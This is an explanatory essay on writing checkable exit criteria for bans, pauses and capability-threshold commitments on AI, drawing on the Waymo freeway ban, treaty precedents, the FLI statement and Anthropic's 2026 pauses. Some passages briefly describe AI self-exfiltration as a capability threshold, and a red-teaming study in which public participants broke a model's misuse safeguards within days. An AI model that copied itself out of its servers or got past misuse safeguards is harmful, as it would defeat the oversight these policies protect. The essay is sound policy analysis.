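# Writing checkable exit criteria for precautionary restrictions on AI systems

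## What an exit criterion is and what makes it checkable

A precautionary restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on building, releasing or using an AI system, imposed before anyone has proved harm. An exit criterion is a condition, stated in advance, that ends or loosens the restriction when it is met. Governments restrict AI through laws and permits, companies restrict themselves, and campaigners press for both. They pay less attention to how a restriction should end than to what it should forbid. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines arms-control and environmental treaties as models for a treaty capping the computing power used to train AI. None of the treaties it examines, which range from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, set out specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely.

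### Bans, pauses and promises to stop

Restrictions on AI take three forms. A ban forbids an activity and sets no date for allowing it again, as in the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people). A pause stops an activity that its proponents expect to resume. In March 2023, for example, the signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A capability-threshold commitment lets work continue but requires the developer to halt or add safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. A company might promise, for example, to stop training if a model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there unaided.

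A restriction's entry trigger is the event or finding that brings it into force. A capability-threshold commitment states its trigger, whereas people who draft a ban or pause usually think the trigger has already happened. The exit criterion needs to be drafted separately, because it is rarely just the reverse of the trigger.

A recent case in California shows why. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*,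 2026).

The incursions stopped on the day the order took effect because driverless Waymo cars were no longer on California freeways, so the absence of incursions can't show that the restriction should end. A restriction that works cuts off the kind of evidence that prompted it, so the exit criterion has to draw on other evidence, such as results from closed tracks, simulators, or the freeway runs that Waymo has continued with trained specialists behind the wheel. Capability thresholds raise a different problem, because a model that has learned to copy itself will probably not unlearn it. A criterion that requires the ability to disappear may never be met, so the drafter has to write about safeguards instead.

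### The parts of a checkable criterion

A criterion is checkable if informed people with opposed interests, given the same evidence, would reach the same verdict on whether it is met. A checkable criterion can still be a bad one. Finke separates verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the condition holds) from accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger), and argues that they generally trade off. The criterion also has to stay accurate under pressure from both sides. Companies with money at stake will work to satisfy the condition whatever its purpose, and other actors may spend resources keeping the limits in place after AI development has become safe.

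Finke ranks accuracy first, national sovereignty second, and verifiability third. That ranking is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. A regulator and a company arguing over a permit don't share that kind of fear, so verifiability probably deserves more weight in their case.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, precisely defines much of what it would forbid. The bill covers, for instance, a site whose peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and whose equipment can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack. Its exit clause is much less precise. Building could resume only after Congress had enacted laws to "ensure", among other things, that AI products are "safe and effective" and that AI's economic gains benefit workers.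 Supporters and opponents of any such law would disagree about whether it ensured those things. The clause also requires the new legislation to terminate the moratorium expressly. Anyone can check whether a statute contains such a sentence, but Congress could write one at any time and for any reason, so its presence would not show whether the danger had changed.

An exit criterion needs nine parts to be checkable. The *restricted act* is what nobody may do for now, and the *hazard* is the harm the restriction guards against. The *measure* is what testers count or observe, and the *pass mark* is the result required to pass. The *amount of evidence* is the number of trials or months of records required; without it, a single clean run would satisfy the pass mark. The *tester* produces the evidence, and the *decider* rules on it. One body can do both jobs, but a company that tests its own product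 and then rules on the result will convince few outsiders. The *deadline* is the date by which the decider must rule, and the *default rule* determines what happens to the restriction if the decider has not ruled by then.

The DMV's condition for Waymo lacks several of these. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction lasts until the company demonstrates that it has taken "effective corrective actions". This is safeguard language, in which a word such as "effective", "adequate" or "safe" serves as the condition with no test attached. The DMV also said Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. That requirement narrows the subject but does not specify how well the cars must perform. The table sets the DMV's public statements beside a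 version with all nine parts. The details on the right are invented for illustration.

| Part | The DMV's public statements | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted act | Driverless operation or testing on California freeways | The same |
| Hazard | Cars entering active construction zones, where people are working | Cars entering closed lanes or passing a police traffic break |
| Measure | "Effective corrective actions" | Number of entries or passes in staged closures and traffic breaks |
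| Pass mark | None | Zero |
| Amount of evidence | None | 600 staged encounters, half of them at night, on the software that will carry passengers |
| Tester | Waymo supplies the evidence | A laboratory that the DMV chooses and Waymo pays |
| Decider | The DMV | The DMV, which may consider only whether the results reach the pass mark |
| Deadline | None | 30 days after the laboratory reports |
| Default rule | The restriction stays | The restriction stays until a passing report arrives; if the DMV then misses its deadline, the restriction ends |

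The right-hand column is open to criticism. Staged closures are a proxy for real roads and may be easier to handle. Six hundred encounters may also be too few. Completing that many without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above roughly one in 200, and a busy fleet might meet 200 closures quickly. But Waymo and its critics can argue about these points before testing starts. Once the report arrives, both sides can tell from the same number whether the cars passed.

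### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides when to end a restriction can end it while the danger remains (premature lifting) or keep it after the danger has gone (needless retention). Waymo may have lifted a restriction prematurely in 2026. The company halted freeway rides in May to fix how its cars handled construction zones, and resumed them in late July after software updates and other improvements. By November its cars were driving into closures again. If Waymo had published a pass mark, outsiders could now tell whether the cars failed the test in July or passed a test that was too easy.

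A little arithmetic shows how the two errors bear on the pass mark. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the danger remains. Let *L* be the loss from lifting the restriction in that case, and *K* the cost of keeping it if the danger has gone. Lifting has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *K*, which is the same as *p* < *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the decider should lift the restriction as soon as the probability of danger, *p*, falls below 50%. If lifting too early is 99 times as harmful as the other error, the decider should wait until *p* falls below 1%.

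Irreversible harm raises *L* relative to *K*. A regulator who keeps a restriction too long can lift it the next month, and the loss is a month's delay. Lifting a restriction too early can also be corrected if reimposing it stops the harm. Driverless cars can leave the freeway within a day, as Waymo's did, but nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has put its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) online for anyone to copy.

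Keeping a restriction too long can also do permanent harm. Waymo says its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure covers all its driverless miles, and freeways may differ. If it holds there too, every month that a freeway restriction is kept needlessly leaves some people injured in human-driven cars who would otherwise have been unhurt. A long pause on AI research could likewise delay treatments until they are too late for some patients. The drafter has to estimate the harm of lifting the restriction too early and of keeping it too long in each case.

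Experiments cannot determine the ratio of *L* to *K*. In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission called judging the acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility" and warned against aiming at zero risk. Setting a pass mark means making that judgment publicly and in advance. People who weigh the two errors differently will want different pass marks, but they can still agree on whether a test result reached the one they settled on.

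### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If a restriction stays until the developer shows that the system is safe, the developer loses. If it lapses on a fixed date unless the regulator shows that the system is dangerous, the regulator loses. A default rule therefore assigns the burden even when the drafters never mention it. For example, a six-month pause that expires automatically puts the burden on whoever wants to extend it, even if the drafters wrote in the preamble that companies must prove their products safe.

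Drafters who leave out an exit have in effect chosen to keep the restriction. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on termination or withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

In European law, the burden of proof depends on the product. For drugs, pesticides and food additives, the law treats a product as dangerous until a business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For most other products, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger. Authorities taking precautionary action may reverse that burden case by case, but not as a general rule. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) reported that most experts do not think the principle calls for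 bans or for a reversed burden of proof. Citing the principle therefore doesn't settle who must prove what, so the drafter has to specify it.

Whoever carries the burden of proof needs the means to meet it. A developer can't prove a model safe if the rule forbids running it even for tests, and a regulator without access to the model can't prove it dangerous. The default rule in the table tries to avoid both problems by splitting the burden. The restriction stays until Waymo produces a passing result. The DMV must then respond, or the restriction ends.

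### Provisional measures in law

Trade law already includes the idea that a precautionary measure is temporary and that whoever imposes it must do some work while it lasts. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, in force since 1995, governs countries' rules for protecting food safety and animal and plant health. These rules must normally be based on scientific evidence, but Article 5.7 lets a country act provisionally on the available information when the evidence is insufficient.

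In a ruling on Japanese restrictions on farm products, the WTO's Appellate Body found that a country must meet all four of the article's requirements. The scientific information must be insufficient, and the country must base its measure on the pertinent information it has. To keep the measure, the country must also seek the information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk, and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". The length of a reasonable period depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to get.

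The government that imposed the restriction must therefore look for evidence, which partly solves the problem of a successful restriction cutting off its own evidence. The European Commission adopted the same approach in its 2000 communication. It made the duration of a provisional measure depend on the progress of scientific knowledge rather than a fixed period, called for continued research and regular review, and said authorities should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse excessive delay.

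Neither text is an exit criterion in the sense used here. The Commission would keep a measure for as long as the data are "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and society considers the risk too high, and opponents could argue about each of those words for years. The article sets no time limit for a review. In *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, Lang (2008) singled out the case of a government that restricts first and then does no research as a difficulty in the law, and described the consequences as "not entirely clear". The agreement doesn't cover AI models, and the Commission acknowledged that other fields might need somewhat different principles. A drafter can borrow the duties to investigate and to review, but has to find the dates and the consequences for missing them elsewhere.

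### The objection that nobody can write the test yet

Many people who favor restricting AI doubt that anyone can say today what evidence would justify lifting restrictions on future systems. A test designed for a chatbot may be a poor measure of a system that runs a laboratory, and a pass mark set in 2026 could look absurd by 2028. David Manheim made a version of this argument in *What's in a Pause?*, a 2023 essay for an online debate. Manheim could not support any concrete proposal for a pause, partly because "we don't have clear criteria", and expected technology to outpace any fixed policy quickly. Manheim proposed an institution with the power to restrict dangerous models, in which safety experts would gradually agree on which kinds of system were safe enough for looser rules.

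The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to three of the nine parts: the measure, the pass mark and the amount of evidence. Drafters can leave those blank and still specify who will fill them in, by what date, by what vote, and what happens if that body deadlocks. Finke recommends an arrangement of this kind. The countries in an agreement would set up a new organization at the start of a fixed period, and when the period ends, the organization would specify the conditions under which AI development can proceed safely. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

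Deferring the test to a body shifts part of the dispute to who sits on that body. It can also reintroduce safeguard language, because "when the experts agree" is no more checkable than "when it is safe" unless someone has written down which experts count and how many must agree. Anyone who defers the test should therefore require the body to produce a criterion with all nine parts and publish it before the results it will be used to judge.

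## Choosing the kind of condition that ends a ban or pause

Before setting a pass mark, the drafter has to decide what kind of condition will end the restriction. It could be a date, an event elsewhere in the world, agreement among experts, public consent, a measured improvement in safety, or approval by a named body. The drafter can also leave out an exit condition. Many proposals combine several of these conditions, and some don't make clear whether meeting one is enough.

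### What earlier treaties offer

Finke compares most of these options for an imagined agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, then raise the cap in steps as agreed conditions are met. No country in this scenario can switch off another's chips, so each complies mainly to protect its reputation.

The eight precedents are the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None of them defines success, so their exit clauses mainly deal with a country that wants to leave early. START ran for 15 years, with an option to extend, and a country could leave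 on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea invoked a similar clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United Nations still does not recognize its withdrawal as legitimate. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice under the Paris Agreement. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from any one country ended the limits for all of them, and Japan eventually gave notice.

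People drafting an AI treaty can therefore copy a withdrawal clause from almost anywhere, but they will have to write the success condition themselves.

Finke judges the candidates by accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty and precedent. Preservation of sovereignty means a country keeps a plausible way out if its own view of AI changes. Precedent means earlier treaties used the condition successfully, and Finke ranks it last. The ranking could change with circumstances. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China in AI and thinks a wider gap would allow more weight on accuracy. Governments that expect large benefits from AI should also care more about accuracy, because they lose more if the limits outlast the danger.

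| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
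| A later body specifies the condition | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's qualitative judgments, and a few are questionable. The precedent for having no condition is graded medium in Finke's table but low in the accompanying text. "Progress in preparedness" includes a vote by an expert council, a mathematical proof about a model's behavior, and a government's filing of a contingency plan. A single grade for verifiability can't fit all of these, because anyone can check whether a government has filed a plan, but honest people could disagree for years about whether experts have reached a consensus. Public consent does not appear in the table.

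### No exit

A drafter can ban something permanently. According to Finke, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, holds that people should never develop certain levels of AI. A permanent ban has no exit condition for companies to game, and everyone can tell whether it is still in force.

Even if a treaty has no exit clause, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end it at any time if all of them consent. Because this requires unanimity, a single government that benefits from the restriction can keep it in place. Article 62 also allows withdrawal in narrow circumstances after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke finds such changes hard to predict, but gives the likely example of a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But a government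 would struggle to call that scenario unforeseen once people have discussed it in print.

National bans are less permanent than they look, because a legislature can usually repeal one with an ordinary majority, whether or not the danger has changed.

Some of the strongest supporters of a ban don't want it to be permanent either. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a web page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it can't, because researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI eventually, or a rogue actor would get around the ban. The page proposes using the time to develop biotechnology that makes future human researchers far more intelligent, so that they could get superintelligence right on the first try. This implies a condition for ending the ban, but the page gives no test for when the researchers are intelligent enough.

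### A fixed date

Anyone can check whether a date has passed. Finke rates fixed time limits highly on verifiability and precedent, and suggests using them as a stopgap until someone works out a better condition. Their weakness is accuracy, because the date arrives whether or not the danger has passed. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can also use the wait to prepare for a burst of training, and everyone with an interest in the renewal vote knows when to lobby.

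The March 2023 open letter shows how drafting can make a date unclear. It called for a pause of "at least" six months, which set a minimum that passed in September 2023 but no end date. A laboratory that had paused and then resumed in October could have said it had complied, and a critic could have replied that only the minimum had passed and nothing else had been settled. The wording "for six months, unless the signatories publish a reason to extend by a further three" would have let both determine whether the pause had ended.

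Short time limits also become political liabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who declined to sign the 2023 letter, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that opponents had since used the letter to attack anyone who worries about advanced AI, assuming that all such people wanted that pause then or want one now.

### An outside event

Some drafters make the end of a restriction depend on something the restricted party does not control. Two American state laws show what can happen.

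In 1998, Wisconsin stopped issuing permits for mines in sulfide ore, which can leak acid and heavy metals into water, unless the applicant could meet two conditions. The applicant had to show that a mine in such ore in the United States or Canada had operated for at least ten years without polluting groundwater or surface water, and that one had been closed for at least ten years without polluting either. The "prove it first" law, as people called it, was more specific than most AI proposals, since it stated a number of years, a region and an agency to verify the evidence. But an applicant with no suitable example could do little except open a mine outside Wisconsin and wait at least 20 years, ten for operation and ten for closure. The law could also be satisfied by poor evidence, because a clean record at a dry site in another state is weak evidence that a mine at a wet site in Wisconsin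 would be safe. The state permitted no sulfide mine under the law, and the legislature repealed it in 2017.

A 1976 California law barred the state's Energy Commission from approving a new nuclear plant until it found that federal authorities had approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level nuclear waste. The condition matched the hazard well, because even a carefully run plant needs somewhere to send its waste. The US Supreme Court let the law stand in 1983, accepting that California had an economic reason to worry about waste that had nowhere to go. But the utilities could not build a national repository, and the federal officials who could had no particular reason to hurry for California's sake. Fifty years after the law passed, the country still had no permanent repository for this waste.

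Several conditions proposed for AI have the same structure. One is the creation of a single, internationally monitored project to develop advanced AI. Finke notes that if the condition names a country that must take part, that country gains considerable influence over whether the restriction ends. Another is a period without AI-related incidents. Finke cites a count of 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a company with no incidents could stay restricted because criminals misused another company's product. Anyone who wanted the restriction to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. And, as in the Waymo case, a period without incidents proves little if the restriction was in force at the time, so Finke's "medium" rating for accuracy seems too high.

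Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the worry that an exit condition will never be met is overblown. Grace compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Grace argues that if AI is as valuable as people say, they will not forget about it, and that the harm from regulating too much is tiny next to the harm from regulating too little.

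In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Grace believes that *L*, the loss from lifting the restriction too early, is much larger than *K*, the loss from keeping it needlessly. Someone who agrees should tolerate a very demanding exit criterion. But the California law is some evidence against the other half of the argument. Nobody forgot about nuclear power, yet the condition stayed in force because the people bound by it couldn't fulfill it and changing the law required a political majority. Even a drafter who shares Grace's estimates gains little from a condition that depends on outsiders if another condition tracks the danger equally well. If there is no such alternative, the drafter can at least add a review date, on which the decider must consider whether the outside event is still the right thing to wait for.

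### Expert consensus

In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely" and under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), contains the full text. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with retired military leaders, clergy and actors.

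The statement clearly requires both conditions, but it is much less clear what would meet the first. "Scientific" could refer to everyone who publishes on AI, to the few hundred people who work on controlling advanced systems, or to national academies of science. "Broad" could mean two-thirds or 95%. The scientists would also have to agree on a prediction ("will be done safely") about a project whose builder, methods and safeguards the statement doesn't specify.

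The same survey result can support opposite verdicts on whether to end a restriction if nobody specified beforehand what the survey must show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, given AI that outperforms people at every task. Suppose that share fell to 5% in a later survey. A company could say that 95% of the field now considered the danger small. An opponent could answer that this 95% would include respondents who put the chance at 9%, and that no one would board an aircraft with those odds.

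One could make a requirement for expert consensus checkable by writing, for example, that at least 90% of a 100-member panel must put the chance of a stated catastrophe within 20 years below one in 1,000 (all invented numbers). Panel members would give their estimates by secret ballot and have no financial ties to AI developers. This would settle whether consensus existed, but the experts could still be wrong, and small probabilities are hard to estimate for a technology with no track record.

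Finke raises a political difficulty with asking experts for an overall probability of disaster. Governments may weigh unemployment against runaway AI differently from the council they appoint, or may be more or less cautious than its members, and will then resent being bound by its answer. Governments could instead list in advance the technical problems they consider central to safety, much as mathematicians have listed prize problems, and ask the council only whether someone has solved them. The experts could then judge existing work without having to predict the future.

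The statement needs to define what it forbids as carefully as the condition that ends the ban. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while FLI's announcement defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was poor at managing people might meet the announcement's definition but not the preamble's, and its developer would need to know which one applied.

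### Public consent

The case for asking the public rests more on legitimacy than on accuracy. If an AI project might kill people who had no say in it, expert approval doesn't obviously entitle anyone to go ahead.

Public opinion can change while the danger stays the same. A company might win people over with a popular product or an advertising campaign, and a frightening film could have the opposite effect. Public consent therefore works better alongside a safety condition than in place of one. FLI's statement requires both.

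"Buy-in" also needs a procedure. In a national US poll that FLI published alongside the statement, 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, summarized the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow from the 5% figure, because people who don't support unregulated development may want light rules or have no opinion. If a poll is to end a restriction, the drafter must fix the exact question, the population, the sample size and the required percentage before anyone collects the answers. A referendum or legislative vote avoids arguments about sampling, but the drafter still has to say whose vote counts when the risk crosses borders.

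A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, "from fire to the printing press" to cellphones, had ever met the statement's two criteria, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The reader exaggerates, since many technologies spread with public enthusiasm, but is right that it is risky to require "strong" support for something new without saying how strong.

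### Measured safety progress

A drafter can instead tie the exit to a result that testers can measure. If the measure is good, this is the most direct approach, because the restriction ends when and only when safety improves. Finke accordingly gives progress in preparedness the only "high" rating for accuracy. This approach also gives the restricted companies a reason to work on safety.

A system can pass a test and still be dangerous. Finke describes an experiment by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on robustness to misuse, in which testers with good incentives tried to get harmful answers out of a protected model. After a combined 3,000 hours, no tester had obtained harmful output on all ten test cases, although many had succeeded on some. The developers then opened a separate challenge with eight levels to the public, and after about five days participants had passed all eight. A pause that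 depended on the first result would have ended before the public challenge exposed the safeguards' weakness. The criterion should state how many testers take part, how the organizers recruit them, and whether the safeguards fail when a tester succeeds on one case or only when a tester succeeds on all ten.

Finke also discusses measures that are further off. One is mathematical proof that an AI system meets safety requirements, which many developers treat as out of reach. Another is a model whose outputs researchers can explain completely by listing the concepts it computes with. Researchers haven't agreed on what makes such a list complete, so a drafter could not use this condition today.

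The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is exact about its restrictions but vague about the conditions for ending them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also require any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to be in a monitored facility, and would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence.

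The conditions for lifting these restrictions "may include" four things. The first is a strong field of research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) with a years-long record of solving problems. The others are an established consensus that alignment methods for superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. The proposal leaves the details open to debate.

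"Years-long" does not specify a number of years, and "strong" and "due caution" are safeguard language. The track record is a deeper problem because, under the treaty, researchers could build it only on models below the cap. It would not directly show that their methods work on the far more capable systems the treaty is meant to prevent, so someone would have to judge how far the results carry over. Scher and colleagues would probably accept that. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and they argue that a shorter pause, such as five years, might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

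### Approval by a named body

When nobody can specify the measurement in advance, the drafter can name a body whose approval ends the restriction. A signed decision is easy to verify, and the body can consider evidence that the drafter didn't foresee. It is harder to tell whether the body had good grounds for approving.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that requiring companies to halt until outside auditors accept their safety cases would currently mean little for the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgment while companies and investors pressed them to approve, and dangerous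 development would continue "with a stamp of approval". Westover also thinks approval before deployment comes too late, since someone could steal a model, or the methods for building it, before the developer asked to deploy it.

As a stopgap, Westover prefers rules that need no judgment about safety, such as a six-month lag before developers may use a new AI model for AI research, or a limit on the computing power they spend on such research. These rules would hold back a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. Westover accepts this because an inaccurate rule that everybody can check may restrain companies more than an accurate standard that nobody can apply. For the longer term, Westover supports attempting an international ban "until we have a science of how to safely build powerful AI", which again raises the problem of recognizing when the condition for ending the ban has been met.

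Finke proposes a compromise between ending the limits on a fixed date and letting a named body decide when to end them. The agreement between countries would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The countries would have to accept the conditions, so that the organization could not impose unusually strict or lax views of its own. If the countries could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

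Finke models the proposal on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. In 1985, governments committed mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was depleted, so Finke reverses the order, setting limits from the start and leaving the conditions for relaxing them until later.

The weak point is what happens if the countries can't agree. Finke says that the agreement should end after five years and that the countries "may agree to extend" it. On a literal reading, if they agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, it lapses, so a country that wants the limits gone only has to block agreement. If the limits stayed in force by default, a country that wanted to keep them could block agreement instead. The drafter can't remove this incentive, but can choose which side the default favors and can weaken the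 incentive by letting a qualified majority decide. Finke suggests something similar, in which the agreement of a designated subset of countries would be enough.

Individual countries could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months by imagining that a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center to house them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale center will take 12 months. A member that gives notice when construction begins would therefore be free of the limit by the time the other country can start training. This notice period is relatively short, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements.

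The estimate leaves no slack. If *B* is the building time, *d* the delay before the member notices the construction, and *N* the notice period, the member is free in time only when

*d* + *N* ≤ *B*.

With *B* and *N* both at four months, *d* has to be zero, so the member must detect the construction and give notice on the day it begins. A 12-month build would give the member eight months to do this. Finke also acknowledges that building times could fall. But a shorter notice period would leave the other members less time to investigate the alarm or persuade the departing member to stay. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause because of how countries have used such clauses in other treaties.

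### Why some supporters leave the bar broad

Many people who call for restrictions know that their conditions are vague and defend the vagueness. Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, describes arguing about this with Dean Ball, who criticized it. Ball said that any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it worldwide would take an enormously powerful organization. He would have stayed silent if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he objected in particular to the exit condition, "until proven safe", because it left unclear how existing research could continue.

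Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who also signed, found this surprising and guessed that the drafters had added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Others defended broad wording. The writer Scott Alexander argued that a statement of values lets people discover how many others share their concern and then work out specific plans. Tegmark argued that reformers were right to oppose child labor before anybody had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice.

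The analogy is a good defense of leaving a detailed test out of a petition. Such a test would lose signatories who agree about the danger but would have chosen another number, and Mowshowitz says he and another signatory put aside their own preferred wordings for this reason. But an inspector deciding whether a particular worker may stay in a factory needs a specific minimum age. Russell described the superintelligence statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That may be a fair summary of what the signatories want, but an official applying it would still have to decide which measures are adequate.

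Vagueness also causes political problems that its defenders tend to overlook. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) discusses the popular proposal to "pace" AI development by matching its speed to how well society can cope. He argues that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack supporters for policies the supporters don't want, while supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. The same could happen to the 2026 call reported in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium is normally temporary, so anyone turning that call into law would have to say what ends it. The more than 60 organizations and experts behind the call could easily include people who would accept a date, people who want proof of safety, and people who would rather the moratorium never ended.

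A campaign can handle this by publishing a petition and a separate annex. The petition states the concern in words that many people can agree to. The annex, which signatories need not endorse, gives at least one exit criterion with all nine parts filled in, so that critics can critique a specific proposal.

### Anthropic's delay, release pause and waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three restrictions on itself in an essay by its chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In the essay, Amodei also asks Congress to regulate the whole industry.

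Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will use the time mainly to improve the models' alignment and the security of their weights. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at improving future ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and says it may grow longer.

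| Restricted act | What ends the restriction | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next generation of models | January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | How much progress is satisfactory |
| General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | How much better, and on which test |
| Using a new frontier model for research on its successors | 14 days after training | Which models count as advancing the frontier |

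Some press coverage confused pausing training with pausing release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to the release of the latest model. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also referred to release, although the article says Anthropic had pushed back training. A company can start training during a release pause, or release a finished model while training of the next one is paused. Journalists who confuse the two will misjudge whether the company has kept its word, which is a good reason to publish the restricted act as a separate line.

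The training delay combines a date with approval by a named body, Anthropic itself. Johnson quotes the company as saying it will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but it has published no criteria for being satisfied. The release pause has something like a measured condition. Amodei said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", which implies that a standard exists, but outsiders can't compare the classifiers with it.

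Amodei reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is moving more than 100 staff to work such as alignment and security, on top of dozens it moved earlier. These figures suggest a serious effort, but they are little evidence of what it achieved. Ten serious flaws might remain after 18,000 repairs, or 10,000 might. The number of researchers working on a problem also doesn't show whether they have solved it.

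StanislavKrym (2026) posted the paragraph on the training delay to the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and readers debated whether the pause was real. One suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another answered that a fake pause, announced so publicly, would prompt a whistleblower to come forward. A third pointed to the drawbacks of moving researchers away from building more capable models.

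The whistleblower argument works for a secret training run in December, which would break a stated promise, but not for training that starts too early in January, because an employee who thought the security still inadequate would have no published standard to judge the company's decision by. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organization METR, what Amodei calls employee-like access. If the security standard were written down, such evaluators could report whether the company had met it without revealing how its defenses work.

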